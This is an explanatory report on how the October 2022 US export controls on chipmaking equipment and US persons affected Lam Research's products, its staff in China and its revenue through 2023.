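# Lam Research and the October 2022 US export controls on chipmaking tools

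## Lam Research's machines and the chips the October 2022 rule covered

Lam Research, based in Fremont, California, makes machines (tools) for fabs, the factories that build chips on silicon wafers. It is one of the five largest toolmakers, along with Applied Materials, ASML, KLA and Tokyo Electron. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, released a rule restricting the supply of tools, parts and American help to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. About 30% of Lam's revenue came from China at the time. Lam stopped the affected shipments and support, and on October 19 it told investors that it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023.

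### Etch and deposition

Lam's main products are deposition machines, which lay a thin film on the wafer, and etching machines, which remove material from it in a pattern, mostly by bombarding the surface with charged particles. A fab repeats these processes, along with others such as printing the patterns with light, over hundreds of steps.

Making a 3D NAND chip takes both deposition and etching. NAND memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, keeps data without power. Chipmakers used to fit more data on a NAND chip by shrinking the memory cells, which lay side by side on the wafer. When shrinking them further was no longer worthwhile, they began to stack the cells instead. The fab first deposits alternating layers of two materials. An etcher then cuts narrow holes down through the stack, and further deposition coats the inside of each hole with the films that hold the charge. A memory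 cell forms wherever a hole passes through a layer. The fab also deposits tungsten in the layers as wiring, so that the chip can address each level of cells.

Every layer of cells needs its own film plus an insulating film to separate it from the next, so a 128-layer chip takes at least 256 films. A 192-layer chip takes at least 384, and if the films stay equally thick, the holes have to be 50% deeper. In its annual report for fiscal 2022, Lam Research warned that even atomic-scale errors in the shape of such tall, thin structures can spoil a device's electrical properties. Each new generation of NAND therefore gives a fab reason to buy more and better deposition and etching equipment. Lam sells machines for each of the steps above: the VECTOR family for depositing insulating films, Flex for etching through them, and ALTUS for depositing the tungsten.

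### Lam's business in September 2022

The last quarter Lam completed before the rule ran to September 25, 2022, and was the first of its fiscal 2023, because its fiscal year ends in late June. On the October 19 earnings call, chief financial officer Doug Bettinger reported revenue of about $5.1 billion, the first time Lam had passed $5 billion in a quarter (MarketBeat, *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022).

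China's 30% share comes to roughly $1.5 billion. It was the largest of any region, ahead of Taiwan at 22% and Korea at 17%, according to the company's press release (Lam Research, 2022). The figure includes sales to fabs that Korean and other foreign companies run in China. Bettinger said that more of the quarter's Chinese revenue came from domestic customers than from foreign ones, but did not give the split, which became important once BIS began to treat the two groups differently.

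Lam reports its sales in two parts. Lam Research (2026) defines systems revenue as sales of new leading-edge machines. Customer support revenue covers spare parts, service, upgrades, and a line of new and refurbished machines for less advanced chips. Support brought in nearly $1.9 billion that quarter, which leaves about $3.2 billion for systems. NAND makers accounted for 39% of systems revenue, or about $1.2 billion, and makers of DRAM, the memory that holds data while a computer works on it, accounted for 13%. In a letter to stockholders, Lam Research (2023) called itself "the established leader in 3D NAND". This is the company's praise of its own products, but the sales figures show how heavily it relied on NAND.

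The support business depends on Lam's installed base, the machines already in customers' fabs, which need parts and service for as long as they run. Lam counts this base in chambers, the sealed vessels in which a machine processes wafers. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors that the number was approaching 80,000, over 30% more than in 2019. The October 7 rule affected income from supporting these machines as well as sales of new ones.

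### Why BIS acted

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous military systems, design and test weapons (including nuclear and hypersonic ones), and track its own citizens. Much of the argument concerned artificial intelligence. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and BIS wanted to limit its access to the chips that AI systems run on.

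BIS restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips because restricting chips alone would have left China free to make its own. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research and industry, which makes it hard for an exporter to tell whose weapons or computers a given chip will end up in. The rule therefore applies based on what a fab can make, regardless of who buys the chips.

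In an October 13 briefing to companies on the controls, the official in charge of export administration said the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in advanced logic and memory chips and would seek "as large of a lead as possible" (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She described the measures as narrow, limited to the chips, equipment and activities of greatest concern. How narrow they were for a toolmaker depends on the thresholds and how the controls used them.

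### The three chip thresholds

The rule covered logic chips, which do the computing in processors, if they had "non-planar" transistors or were made at a production node of 16/14 nanometres (nm) or less. A node is a generation of manufacturing, and its number no longer matches the length of any particular part. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, lets current through another, the channel. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the wafer with the gate on top. Kendler named two designs as non-planar, the FinFET and the gate-all-around transistor. In a FinFET, the channel stands up as a fin and the gate wraps over three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel. The extra contact helps the gate shut off the current when the transistor is very small.

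Most chipmakers moved to fin transistors at 16 or 14 nm, so both tests usually cover the same fabs. But the regulation joins the tests with "or", so a fin transistor made at 22 nm would also count. The press release of the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), combined them into a single condition, which is slightly narrower than the law.

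The rule covered DRAM chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. A DRAM chip is a dense grid of cells, and the pitch is the distance from one line of the grid to the same point on the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of one line. A smaller half-pitch fits more cells into the same area.

The rule covered NAND chips with 128 layers or more. Width would have been a poor measure because makers of 3D NAND increase capacity by adding layers.

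The rule's memory thresholds were behind the leading edge of the time. On the October call, Bettinger said that Lam's NAND customers were adding capacity mainly for 192-layer-class chips and that DRAM makers were converting to the 1Z and 1-alpha generations, both below 18 nm. A Chinese memory maker that tried to keep up with its foreign rivals would have to make chips the rule covered, and memory was Lam's largest market.

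### The list of machines

BIS used two controls on goods. The first added a new category, 3B090, to the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items that need a licence for some destinations. Anyone sending a machine in that category to China needed a licence, whatever chips the receiving fab made. The category also covered parts specially designed for the listed machines.

The rule's entries describe machines by capability, not by maker or model. All of them concern deposition, and nearly all concern metals, especially the cobalt and tungsten that fill the smallest connections in a chip. Comparing the entries with the product descriptions in Lam's annual report gives a fair idea of which machines the rule covered, though whether it covered a particular machine depends on how that machine is configured.

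| Capability in category 3B090 | Nearest Lam product family |
|---|---|
| Depositing cobalt by electroplating | SABRE, which can deposit cobalt for logic chips as well as copper |
| Chemical vapour deposition that fills a gap with tungsten or cobalt from the bottom up, leaving no void wider than 3 nm | ALTUS, for tungsten |
| Atomic layer deposition that fills openings under 40 nm wide, and over five times as deep, with tungsten or cobalt and no voids, below 500 °C | ALTUS, for tungsten |
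| Making tungsten contacts with set plasma treatments in one chamber or under vacuum | ALTUS, depending on the chemistry |
| Physical vapour deposition of thin cobalt layers | None in Lam's product table |

The 3B090 list includes no etching machines. Dry etching machines stayed in an older category, 3B991, which BIS controls for anti-terrorism reasons. That control required a licence for exports to Iran, Syria or North Korea, but not to China. Lam's machines that deposit insulating films were also outside 3B090. If the list had been the only restriction, Lam could have kept selling most of its catalogue to any Chinese fab.

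Kendler said that BIS had picked tools that were essential for high-end chips and made only in the United States. Choosing such tools makes sense because a Chinese fab could not order the same machines from Japan. Even a short list can do damage. Bettinger remarked on the October call, while discussing another toolmaker's forecast, that there is no sense in buying one machine if you can't buy the rest of the line. For the same reason, a fab has little use for more etchers if it has no way to fill its tungsten contacts.

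### The end-use control

The second control, § 744.23 of the export regulations, affected much more of Lam's business. It was an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what an item will be used for. A company needed a licence to send any item subject to the regulations to a fab in China if the fab made chips past any of the three thresholds and the company knew the item would be used to develop or produce chips there.

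"Any item" includes both an etcher and a replacement valve for an etcher that Lam sold in 2019. The regulations ordinarily let companies ship certain goods, including replacement parts, without applying for a license, but BIS allowed no exceptions to § 744.23. For the machines in 3B090, it kept only an exception for US government shipments. Goods on the dock or in transit on October 7 could go ahead if the export was complete before November 7. On the October call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked about machines in Chinese fabs that Lam might have delivered unfinished during the supply shortages and that still lacked parts. Bettinger would not say whether there were any, but said that if there were, "we can't ship anything to them".

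Items "subject to the regulations" include American-made goods wherever they are and some foreign-made goods with American content or technology. For goods outside that definition, BIS added a separate limit on what US persons could ship or service.

Much then depends on what an exporter knows. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) explains that "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and that the government can infer it from wilful blindness. Kendler said BIS expected companies to notice, for example, when a buyer orders equipment specially designed for covered chips but says it is for older chips.

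Another clause applied when the exporter knew that an item was for chip production at a Chinese fab but did not know whether the fab made covered chips. In that case, the licence requirement covered only items in certain groups of the control list's electronics category, rather than every item. Those groups include chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. Lam's etchers belong to one of them, so Lam had to establish that a fab stayed below the thresholds before it could ship an etcher there without a licence.

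The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chip companies, objected to this burden in its comments to BIS. It counted tens of millions of affected items, most of them on sale in China for years, and said that the checks could cost more than the profit on a sale. It also argued that if a control bound only American exporters, buyers would in time turn to foreign competitors and the goods would still reach China. This second objection is stronger against the end-use control than against the list, because BIS had confined the list to machines that only American companies made, while § 744.23 covered whole classes of equipment, including etchers, that Tokyo Electron also sold.

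### Fabs that make both kinds of chip

Under § 744.23, if a fab makes covered chips, the control applies to items for making any chips there, including old and simple ones. Archer told investors on October 19 that, as Lam understood it, a facility making both covered and uncovered chips would "likely fall under the restricted category", and that a customer who wanted machines for uncovered chips would have to put them in a facility that clearly made no covered chips. He added that customers were still working this out.

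BIS published its own answer nine days later. Its first FAQs, Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022), used the regulations' existing definition of "facility" as a building or outdoor area that people use for a particular purpose. A summary by another law firm, Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022), notes that BIS also addressed buildings with several product lines. The January 2023 version, Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), gives the example of a campus where one building makes 14 nm chips and another makes 28 nm chips. Each building is a separate facility, so a covered line brings its whole building under the control but not the building next door, provided the supplier takes enough care to ensure that its goods are really for the second building. This meant that Lam had read the rule correctly,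 and that Chinese chipmakers could keep buying for their older lines if they housed them in a separate building.

### Who could get a licence

BIS can grant the required licences, but for Chinese-owned fabs making covered chips it set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. BIS expected about 50 extra applications a year from the list of machines and 25 from the end-use controls on chip and tool production. That is very few for an industry that ships parts to Chinese fabs all the time, so BIS seems to have expected companies to give up the business rather than apply.

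Officials would review fabs in China case by case if their owners had headquarters in the United States or in one of two groups of partner countries that include South Korea and Taiwan. They would weigh the level of technology, the fab's customers and its plans for complying with the rule. The distinction mattered because foreign companies had built some of the most advanced fabs in China, including Samsung's NAND plant in Xi'an.

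Even a sympathetic review takes time, and a fab that cannot get parts soon has idle machines. BIS therefore authorised some multinationals to carry on, for one year according to press reports. Its January 2023 answers confirmed that it had issued these authorisations "in limited circumstance" but named no companies. The holder was to give each supplier a copy, and the two would decide together whether a shipment met the terms. Archer said that multinational customers could receive both shipments and service, and that Lam's business with them was effectively unchanged. The business Lam had removed from its plans was mainly with domestic Chinese customers making covered chips.

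### One etcher, three fabs

Suppose three customers in China order the same Lam machine, a Flex etcher for insulating films. The etcher is not in 3B090, the rule's list of machines, so that list does not require a licence for any of the three orders.

The first customer is a Chinese company whose fab makes 128-layer NAND, which is exactly the rule's threshold. Lam knows this because selling such an etcher involves learning what it will etch. Lam needs a licence under § 744.23 and should expect a refusal. The same applies to every spare part for the Lam machines the fab already runs. Lam could ship if the most advanced chips made in the building were 127-layer NAND.

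The second customer is a Chinese fab that makes 28 nm logic chips with planar transistors. Lam can send the etcher without a licence if it has good grounds to believe that the building makes nothing past the thresholds, and if the owner is not on the Entity List. This is the BIS list of organisations to which exports need a licence, which is often refused. If the owner installs a 14 nm line on the floor above, the whole building becomes a covered fab and the first customer's rules apply. Lam also needs a licence if it cannot find out what is on that floor. It would need one to send this customer an ALTUS machine with one of the listed tungsten capabilities, even if the building contained only 28 nm lines.

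The third customer is a Korean-owned fab in China that makes 128-layer NAND, like the first. The same licence requirement applies, because § 744.23 depends on where the fab is and what it makes. But BIS reviews the case on its merits, and if the owner holds one of the authorisations, Lam can ship the etcher and keep servicing it while the authorisation lasts.

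## The restriction on US persons and the withdrawal of Lam's staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted what Americans could do for Chinese fabs. This part of the rule, an amendment to § 744.6 of the export regulations, took effect on October 12, 2022, five days after the main controls on chipmaking goods. It applies to "US persons", which BIS defined in its October 28 answers as US citizens, green-card holders and certain protected people such as refugees; companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches; and anyone in the United States. Lam is therefore a US person, as is an American engineer working in China for a Dutch company.

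### Which acts need a licence

Section 744.6 is older than the October 7 rule. It forbids US persons to "support" certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence activities without a licence, and it allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to notify people that a particular activity could amount to such support. In October 2022, BIS used that power to notify every US person by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

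The notice covers three acts: shipping an item to a fab in China or moving it there from elsewhere in the country, facilitating such a shipment, and servicing an item. The conditions that determine whether goods need a licence also apply to these acts, including the clause for people who do not know whether a fab makes covered chips.

All of this applies only to items that are not subject to the export regulations, such as a foreign machine with little American content. Section 744.23, the end-use control, already covered the rest. The staff rule still allowed an American to do work such as running YMTC's payroll, so it was much narrower than a ban on working for Chinese chip companies, although some early coverage described it as one.

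The word "facilitating" left some doubt about whether the restriction covered clerical staff. In its October 28 answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the restriction applied to people who authorise a shipment, deliver the item or service it. It did not cover administrative and clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents, unless there was evidence that the person knew of a violation. When BIS updated the answers in January 2023, it added Macau and left this guidance otherwise unchanged.

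Officials would review licence applications the same way they reviewed applications for goods. BIS expected only five extra applications a year from the clause on shipments to fabs known to make covered chips.

### Why BIS restricted people as well as goods

One reason for the restriction on US persons was that controls on goods only work on goods within US jurisdiction. A Chinese fab could buy a machine that American law did not reach and have an American engineer keep it running. In the preamble to the October 7 rule, BIS said it wanted to control both services and foreign-made items outside the regulations.

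The other reason was that the existing controls on Americans' work generally applied only if the person knew that it contributed to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Congress had told the government to control such work in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Military-civil fusion makes it as hard for an engineer who adjusts an etcher to know whether the work contributes to weapons as it is for an exporter. BIS therefore decided that producing advanced chips *could* support weapons programmes, so an engineer who helps to make them needs a licence even if nobody knows where the chips will go.

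The engineer may also not know what the fab makes. For chipmaking equipment this is no excuse, because the clause on unknown fabs applies. Without that clause, people would have had a reason not to ask. BIS told people to check public information, market data, the machine's capability and the customer's own statements, and offered to give an opinion on particular fabs.

The link to weapons of mass destruction is easier to accept for supercomputer processors than for laptop memory. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which included replies to public comments. One commenter had pointed out that no US ally had told its citizens that helping to make advanced chips in China could in itself count as supporting such weapons. BIS did not dispute this, but replied that it had adjusted the rule so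 that Americans could keep working for companies from allied countries.

### Three employees and one machine

Suppose a Chinese-owned fab that makes 128-layer NAND asks Lam to repair an etcher. Lam has three engineers who could go: a US citizen, a Chinese citizen with a US green card, and a Chinese citizen who has no green card and works for Lam's subsidiary in Shanghai.

The first case is a machine outside the export regulations, which may be rare for Lam. An example would be an etcher from its Malaysian factory with very little American content. The US citizen cannot service it without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The same is true of the green-card holder, despite their Chinese citizenship. The third engineer is not a US person, and neither is the subsidiary if it is a company under Chinese law (a branch of the Californian company would be a US person). The staff rule does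 not stop this engineer from doing the repair.

The restriction on US persons applies to Lam itself. If a fab's service contract is with Lam in California, then Lam is servicing the machine, even if it sends a Chinese engineer. An American manager in Fremont who authorised the shipment of a foreign-made part for the job would also need a licence.

If the etcher is American-made, as in the examples of the previous section, the servicing clause of the staff rule applies to none of the three, because it covers only items not subject to the regulations. The controls on goods apply instead. An American-made valve needs a licence under § 744.23 no matter who carries it into the fab, even if it has been on a shelf in Shanghai since before the rule, because the control includes transfers within China. The same goes for software and technical information subject to the regulations. In the 2023 revision,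 BIS warned that this applies to anyone who acquired such technology in the United States and passes it on to Chinese nationals, whether or not they are a US person.

Any of the three could perhaps tighten a bolt, but a repair that needed an American part, a software update or Lam's technical data would require a licence. So Lam could not have solved its problem by replacing its American staff with Chinese staff.

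### The withdrawal in October 2022

On the day it released the rule, BIS also put Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, on its "unverified list". The list restricts what companies can buy if US officials have been unable to check how they use American goods.

On October 12, Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Lam, KLA and Applied Materials had started to pull employees from YMTC, or were preparing to, and that the withdrawals would take place that week. Bloomberg did not say how many employees were involved, and wrote that it was unclear whether the unverified list or one of the other restrictions was the cause.

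The Wall Street Journal had published some of the details earlier. *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article by Pan, Cao and Qu, summarised the Journal's report that Lam and KLA had pulled US engineers out of supporting equipment at Chinese customers, including YMTC. Bloomberg had written of employees in general. If only Americans left, the staff rule is the most likely explanation. If everyone left, the controls on parts explain it better, or the toolmakers were being careful while their lawyers read the rule. Reporters from the Post visited Lam's Shanghai office, where a marketing official told them that the company had nothing to say.

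On Lam's October 19 earnings call, Archer told investors that the company had "ceased shipments and support as required", according to MarketBeat's transcript. He did not name YMTC or mention engineers leaving a site. The accounts of staff leaving YMTC come from unnamed sources, but they are plausible because engineers have little to do at a fab they are not allowed to support.

An analyst from Needham & Company said on the same call that the market seemed confused about the licence requirement for US citizens in China, and asked whether it affected more customers than the equipment controls did. Archer answered that he believed it affected "that same set" of customers, those on a restricted list or making restricted technologies.

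ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers with light, reacted more broadly. In a memo that a source showed or described to Pan and colleagues, ASML asked its US employees, including green-card holders, not to serve any customers in China, directly or indirectly, until further notice. The company was "still actively assessing which particular fabs are affected". The rule did not cover every fab in China, but a blanket stop is the safe choice for a company that does not yet know which fabs make covered chips.

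The restriction on US persons also mattered more to ASML than to Lam. ASML's Dutch parent is not a US person, and where its machines were outside the US regulations, BIS could restrict its work through its American employees. ASML could in principle send Dutch engineers instead. Lam could not do the same, because the controls on goods already stopped most of the work its engineers would have done.

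Some companies went further than the rule required. In the 2023 revision, BIS wrote that it regretted that companies might have paused or ended activities the rule did not restrict.

### What YMTC lost and what it went on making

Toolmakers often send employees to a customer's fab to help fine-tune its manufacturing processes, as Bloomberg noted. A new etcher does not come with the right settings for a particular chip, so engineers have to find the gas mixture, pressure and plasma power that suit the customer's stack of films, and adjust them as parts of the chamber wear. Unlike the fab's own staff, the toolmaker's engineers have done this on many other machines.

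Lam's staff also help to get new machines running. Archer said on the MarketBeat call that a Lam service using data from the equipment had cut the time one large memory maker needed to release new tools to production by more than 20%. A fab that loses this help can keep running the processes it has already mastered, at least for a while, but it will have more trouble installing machines, raising the share of working chips and moving to a new generation.

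The withdrawal also had a drawback for the United States, because it removed a safeguard against Chinese fabs reselling equipment to military producers. When a commenter raised this concern, BIS replied that toolmakers typically have staff on site, among other safeguards.

In the first week, many people expected the effect on Chinese chipmaking to be severe. Bloomberg wrote that the rules could jeopardise the operations of hundreds of Chinese chip companies. Shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, fell 9.3% over three days, and an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence halved his forecast for its 2023 growth. But companies were still trying to understand the rule, and SMIC's share price is weak evidence of whether a NAND line in another city could run without Lam's engineers.

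One of Bloomberg's sources was less gloomy, and expected YMTC to keep some production lines going on stockpiled components. Asked about spare parts on the MarketBeat call, Bettinger said customers, including local Chinese ones, had built up a little inventory during the supply shortages, but "not like a crazy amount". YMTC also still had the machines it had bought before October 7, since the rule restricted new shipments and help but did not require anyone to remove installed machines.

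In December 2022, BIS added YMTC to the Entity List. A listing applies to the whole company, so Lam now needed a licence to send items subject to the regulations to any YMTC building, including one that made only older chips.

YMTC nevertheless kept making advanced NAND. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a solid-state drive that went on sale in July 2023. This is weak evidence that YMTC could manage without American help, because the company had developed that generation before the rule and could have made the chip on machines that Lam and others had already installed and tuned. In early 2025, TechInsights reported a YMTC chip with about 270 layers, more than twice the rule's threshold, in another consumer drive. This is stronger evidence, because by then YMTC had been without the toolmakers' normal support for over two years.

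The 270-layer chip is hard to reconcile with the claim that the withdrawal crippled YMTC, since the company kept an advanced fab running and brought out a new generation. But one cannot tell from a chip bought in a shop how many wafers the fab spoiled to make it, how much YMTC could produce, or how it divided the work between old American machines and Chinese replacements. The withdrawal may well have made YMTC's progress slower and more expensive.

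### The October 2023 revision

The revised rule took effect on November 17, 2023. Its main change to § 744.6 was an exclusion for US persons who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, unless a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo owns a majority of the employer. These employees no longer needed a licence under § 744.6 for shipping, facilitation or servicing. This settled ASML's problem with its American engineers as far as § 744.6 was concerned.

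It changed less for Lam. The US citizen and the green-card holder in the example above could now service the imaginary Malaysian etcher, as their Chinese colleague could. None of them could bring an American valve without a licence, because § 744.23 still applied to the valve. The staff rule continued to restrict mainly Americans working for Chinese companies, such as an engineer with a US passport at a Chinese toolmaker. Pan and colleagues noted in 2022 that such engineers and executives played an important part in China's chip industry.

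BIS also changed the rule's scope. According to a legal summary, JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*, the restrictions now applied in Macau and all countries under US arms embargoes, including China, but only to facilities whose owner or ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places. The staff rule therefore no longer covered Korean-owned fabs in China. "Servicing" now included installation, which the 2022 text had not mentioned. BIS also replaced the reference to a facility that "fabricates" covered chips with one where their "production" occurs, because some companies had read the old wording as covering only the clean room. BIS meant the new wording to cover research fabs that carry out early manufacturing steps, but not offices where people only design chips.

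BIS defined "facilitating" as making a shipment easier by helping to bring it about. Legal advice, order processing and invoicing did not count when administrative staff were only carrying out someone else's decision. A US person who oversaw a business in China and took part in decisions to ship restricted items needed a licence, unless the new exclusion applied. BIS added that it would look at what an executive knew or should have known, and that a company could break the rules by keeping information from its executives to avoid the licence requirement.

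## The $2 to 2.5 billion estimate and Lam's revenue in 2023

Archer told investors on October 19, 2022 that the rule would cost Lam $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in calendar 2023, but he gave no calculation. Most of what outsiders can tell about the figure comes from analysts' questions on the call, which are in MarketBeat's transcript.

### What the estimate counted

The estimate included new machines, spare parts and service. A JPMorgan analyst asked how it was split between machines and the rest, and Archer declined to say. The lost customers were mainly Chinese-owned, since BIS had authorised some multinationals to carry on. Archer said Lam had also allowed for fabs that made both chips covered by the controls and chips that weren't, so part of the estimate was a guess about how Chinese companies would arrange their buildings.

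A Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether Lam had assumed that sales to these customers would grow. Archer said it had assumed "some growth in 2023 over 2022", but didn't say how much. Lam was therefore estimating sales forgone, which can be larger than the fall in its reported sales. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the restricted customers bought $1.8 billion of equipment in 2022 and that Lam had expected them to buy $2.2 billion in 2023. If Lam lost all of those sales, it would put the loss at $2.2 billion, but its reported sales would fall by $1.8 billion, because the other $400 million was expected growth.

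Archer also assumed that no other customers would make up for the lost sales in 2023. If YMTC makes fewer memory chips, its foreign rivals can sell more, and they may need more of Lam's machines to make them. Archer thought this unlikely within the year, which was reasonable because memory makers already had more chips than they could sell. Over a longer period, Lam might recover some of the business through other customers, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost in later years.

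Lam did not expect to lose much on machines it had already built for the restricted customers. Bettinger said it could rework most of them for other customers.

### The estimate compared with Lam's sales

In the September 2022 quarter, the last before the rule, Lam's revenue was running at $20.3 billion a year, including $6.1 billion from China. The estimated loss of $2 to 2.5 billion was 10 to 12% of the total and a third to two-fifths of the Chinese revenue. Both shares are slightly too high, because the loss estimate includes growth and the revenue figures do not.

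The claim that Lam could lose 30% of its revenue treats all of its sales in China as lost. A loss that large would have been $6.1 billion a year, at least 2.4 times what Lam expected. For that to happen, Lam would have had to lose every customer in China, including the foreign-owned fabs and the Chinese fabs that made only older chips.

### The first quarter under the rule

For the December 2022 quarter, Lam forecast revenue of $5.1 billion, plus or minus $300 million. Bettinger said the forecast would have been "decently higher" without the rule. A Barclays analyst was puzzled that Lam was forecasting about the same revenue as in the quarter before, since a loss of $2 billion a year is $500 million a quarter. Archer replied that supply shortages were easing, which let Lam make up a little of the loss by delivering more to other customers.

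Lam Research reported record quarterly revenue of $5.28 billion in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US securities regulator. Revenue from China fell 17% from the previous quarter. Caixin's *China Weighs on U.S. Chipmaking Gear Specialist Lam Research* (2023) attributed the drop to both weak demand for memory and the US controls.

Lam could set a record while losing Chinese sales because it had a backlog. During the shortages it had shipped many machines with parts missing, and it could not count all the revenue from them until it finished them. Its deferred revenue, which includes such machines and customers' advance payments, fell by nearly $800 million during the quarter. By the end of March 2023 Lam had completed almost all the unfinished machines. The backlog had offset some of the lost sales in the first months of the rule. The $2 billion to $2.5 billion estimate starts in January,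 so it excludes whatever Lam lost in those months.

The rule also affected profit. Lam's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering its goods, had been 46% in the September quarter, and the company forecast 44.5% for the December quarter. Bettinger said the main reason was that Lam had "lost some very profitable customers in the China region". The actual December margin was 45.1%. At Lam's level of revenue, each percentage point of margin was worth about $50 million a quarter.

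### The April 2023 clarification

Six months later, Lam put some of the lost sales back into its forecast. In Lam Research's *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), held on April 19, Archer said that the US government had notified the company of a clarification to the October rule. Lam could now ship certain machines it had excluded from its forecast, and expected to do so in the second half of the year. Bettinger estimated that these shipments would bring in "a few hundred million dollars" of revenue in 2023.

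The clarification concerned how to determine whether a shipment fell within the technical limits, which had not changed. Archer said Lam had given a range because it knew in October that it needed an answer on some shipments. He did not explain the test or name the customers, but later in the call he referred to "trailing-edge shipments", which are machines for making older kinds of chip.

Lam had probably been stricter with itself than the government required, though an analyst on the call described the change as a "relaxation" of the constraints. The original estimate was a loss of $2 to 2.5 billion, so adding back a few hundred million dollars puts the expected loss near $2 billion, or perhaps a little below.

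### Revenue by quarter

The next table shows Lam's revenue from the last quarter before the rule to the end of 2023. The totals and percentages come from the company's results in the January filing, Lam Research's *Form 8-K* (2023) of April, the July release by Lam Research (2023), and Lam Research's *Form 8-K* (2023) of October. Lam Research's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter that ended in December 2023 gives exact revenue from China for four of the six quarters, or the figures needed to calculate it. For the March and June 2023 quarters, revenue from China is the total multiplied by a rounded percentage.

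| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($ million) | China's share | Revenue from China ($ million) | Revenue from elsewhere ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 5,074 | 30% | 1,530 | 3,544 |
| December 2022 | 5,278 | 24% | 1,264 | 4,014 |
| March 2023 | 3,870 | 22% | about 850 | about 3,020 |
| June 2023 | 3,207 | 26% | about 830 | about 2,370 |
| September 2023 | 3,482 | 48% | 1,687 | 1,795 |
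| December 2023 | 3,758 | 40% | 1,493 | 2,265 |

Lam's revenue fell from $19.0 billion in calendar 2022 to $14.3 billion in 2023, a drop of $4.7 billion, or 25%. Revenue from China was about $4.9 billion in 2023. If China's share in the first quarter of 2022 was close to the 30 or 31% of the next two quarters, revenue from China was about $5.5 billion in 2022 and fell by only around $0.6 billion in 2023.

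Lam's total revenue fell mostly because customers outside China spent less, while its Chinese revenue held up because customers the rule did not restrict bought more. These totals therefore don't support a claim that the rule cost Lam twice what it had forecast, or only a quarter of that forecast.

Lam's fiscal year is another source of confusion. Fiscal 2023 ran from mid-2022 to mid-2023, so its first quarter ended before the rule existed, and the backlog supported record revenue in its second. Lam Research's *Letter to Our Stockholders* reported revenue of $17.4 billion for the full year, up from the year before despite the export restrictions.

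### The memory downturn

Memory makers had produced too many chips, and demand for phones, computers and other devices weakened in 2022, so memory makers ran their fabs below capacity and cancelled or delayed new equipment. In April 2023 Archer expected spending on memory equipment to fall by about 50% for the year, with NAND falling most. Bettinger said he could not remember a drop that large.

This affected Lam more than most toolmakers because it relies on NAND makers. Its systems revenue from them fell from about $1.2 billion in the September 2022 quarter to about $310 million a year later. That drop accounts for well over half of the fall in Lam's quarterly revenue between those dates.

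Customer support revenue also fell, since idle machines wear out fewer parts. It dropped by a quarter over the same twelve months, from $1.89 billion to $1.43 billion. Lam had warned of this on its January 2023 call, according to another MarketBeat transcript, and attributed it to both the restrictions in China and low spending on memory.

Subtracting the memory downturn from the total does not isolate the effect of the rule, because the downturn and the rule's effect overlap. Chinese memory makers were among the customers that Lam had lost, so an etcher that Lam could not sell to YMTC counts both as a sale lost to the rule and as part of the decline in memory. No one knows what the restricted companies would have bought in 2023 without the rule. They might have kept building through the glut to catch up, or they might have cut their orders as their foreign rivals did, in which case Lam's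 estimate was too high because it assumed growth.

### Chinese orders for older chips

While memory makers were cutting back, Chinese fabs were buying equipment for older logic chips. By April 2023, Lam could see the orders coming. It had expected deferred revenue to fall by about $500 million in the March quarter, but the balance stayed at $2 billion because newer customers had paid larger deposits than expected. Bettinger said these customers mostly made older logic chips and had "a decent Chinese footprint". He expected Lam to deliver most of their machines in the second half of the year.

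Lam's Chinese revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2023 to $3.2 billion in the second. The April clarification can explain only a small part of this increase, about a fifth if "a few hundred million" means $300 million. Lam Research (2023) told investors in October that most of the September quarter's Chinese revenue had come from domestic customers, and that Chinese DRAM makers were also spending more than it had expected.

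China's share of revenue rose to 48% in the September 2023 quarter, mainly because revenue from everywhere else had halved from a year earlier. Chinese revenue grew 10% over the same period. If the rest of the world had bought as much as it did in the September 2022 quarter, the same Chinese sales would have made up 32% of the total, hardly more than before the rule. Archer said on the October call that China's share was so high partly because other customers were not spending.

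The rule may have caused some of the new Chinese orders. On the April call, an analyst from UBS suggested that Chinese companies were "pouring all their money into lagging edge" because it was all they were allowed to buy. Archer answered that the demand was real, and that every region was trying to build up its own chip production. Both could be true, but to the extent that the analyst was right, Lam recovered from some Chinese customers part of what it lost from others, and the net cost of the rule was less than $2 billion. Lam's estimate did not account for this, since it covered only the customers that Lam could no longer supply.

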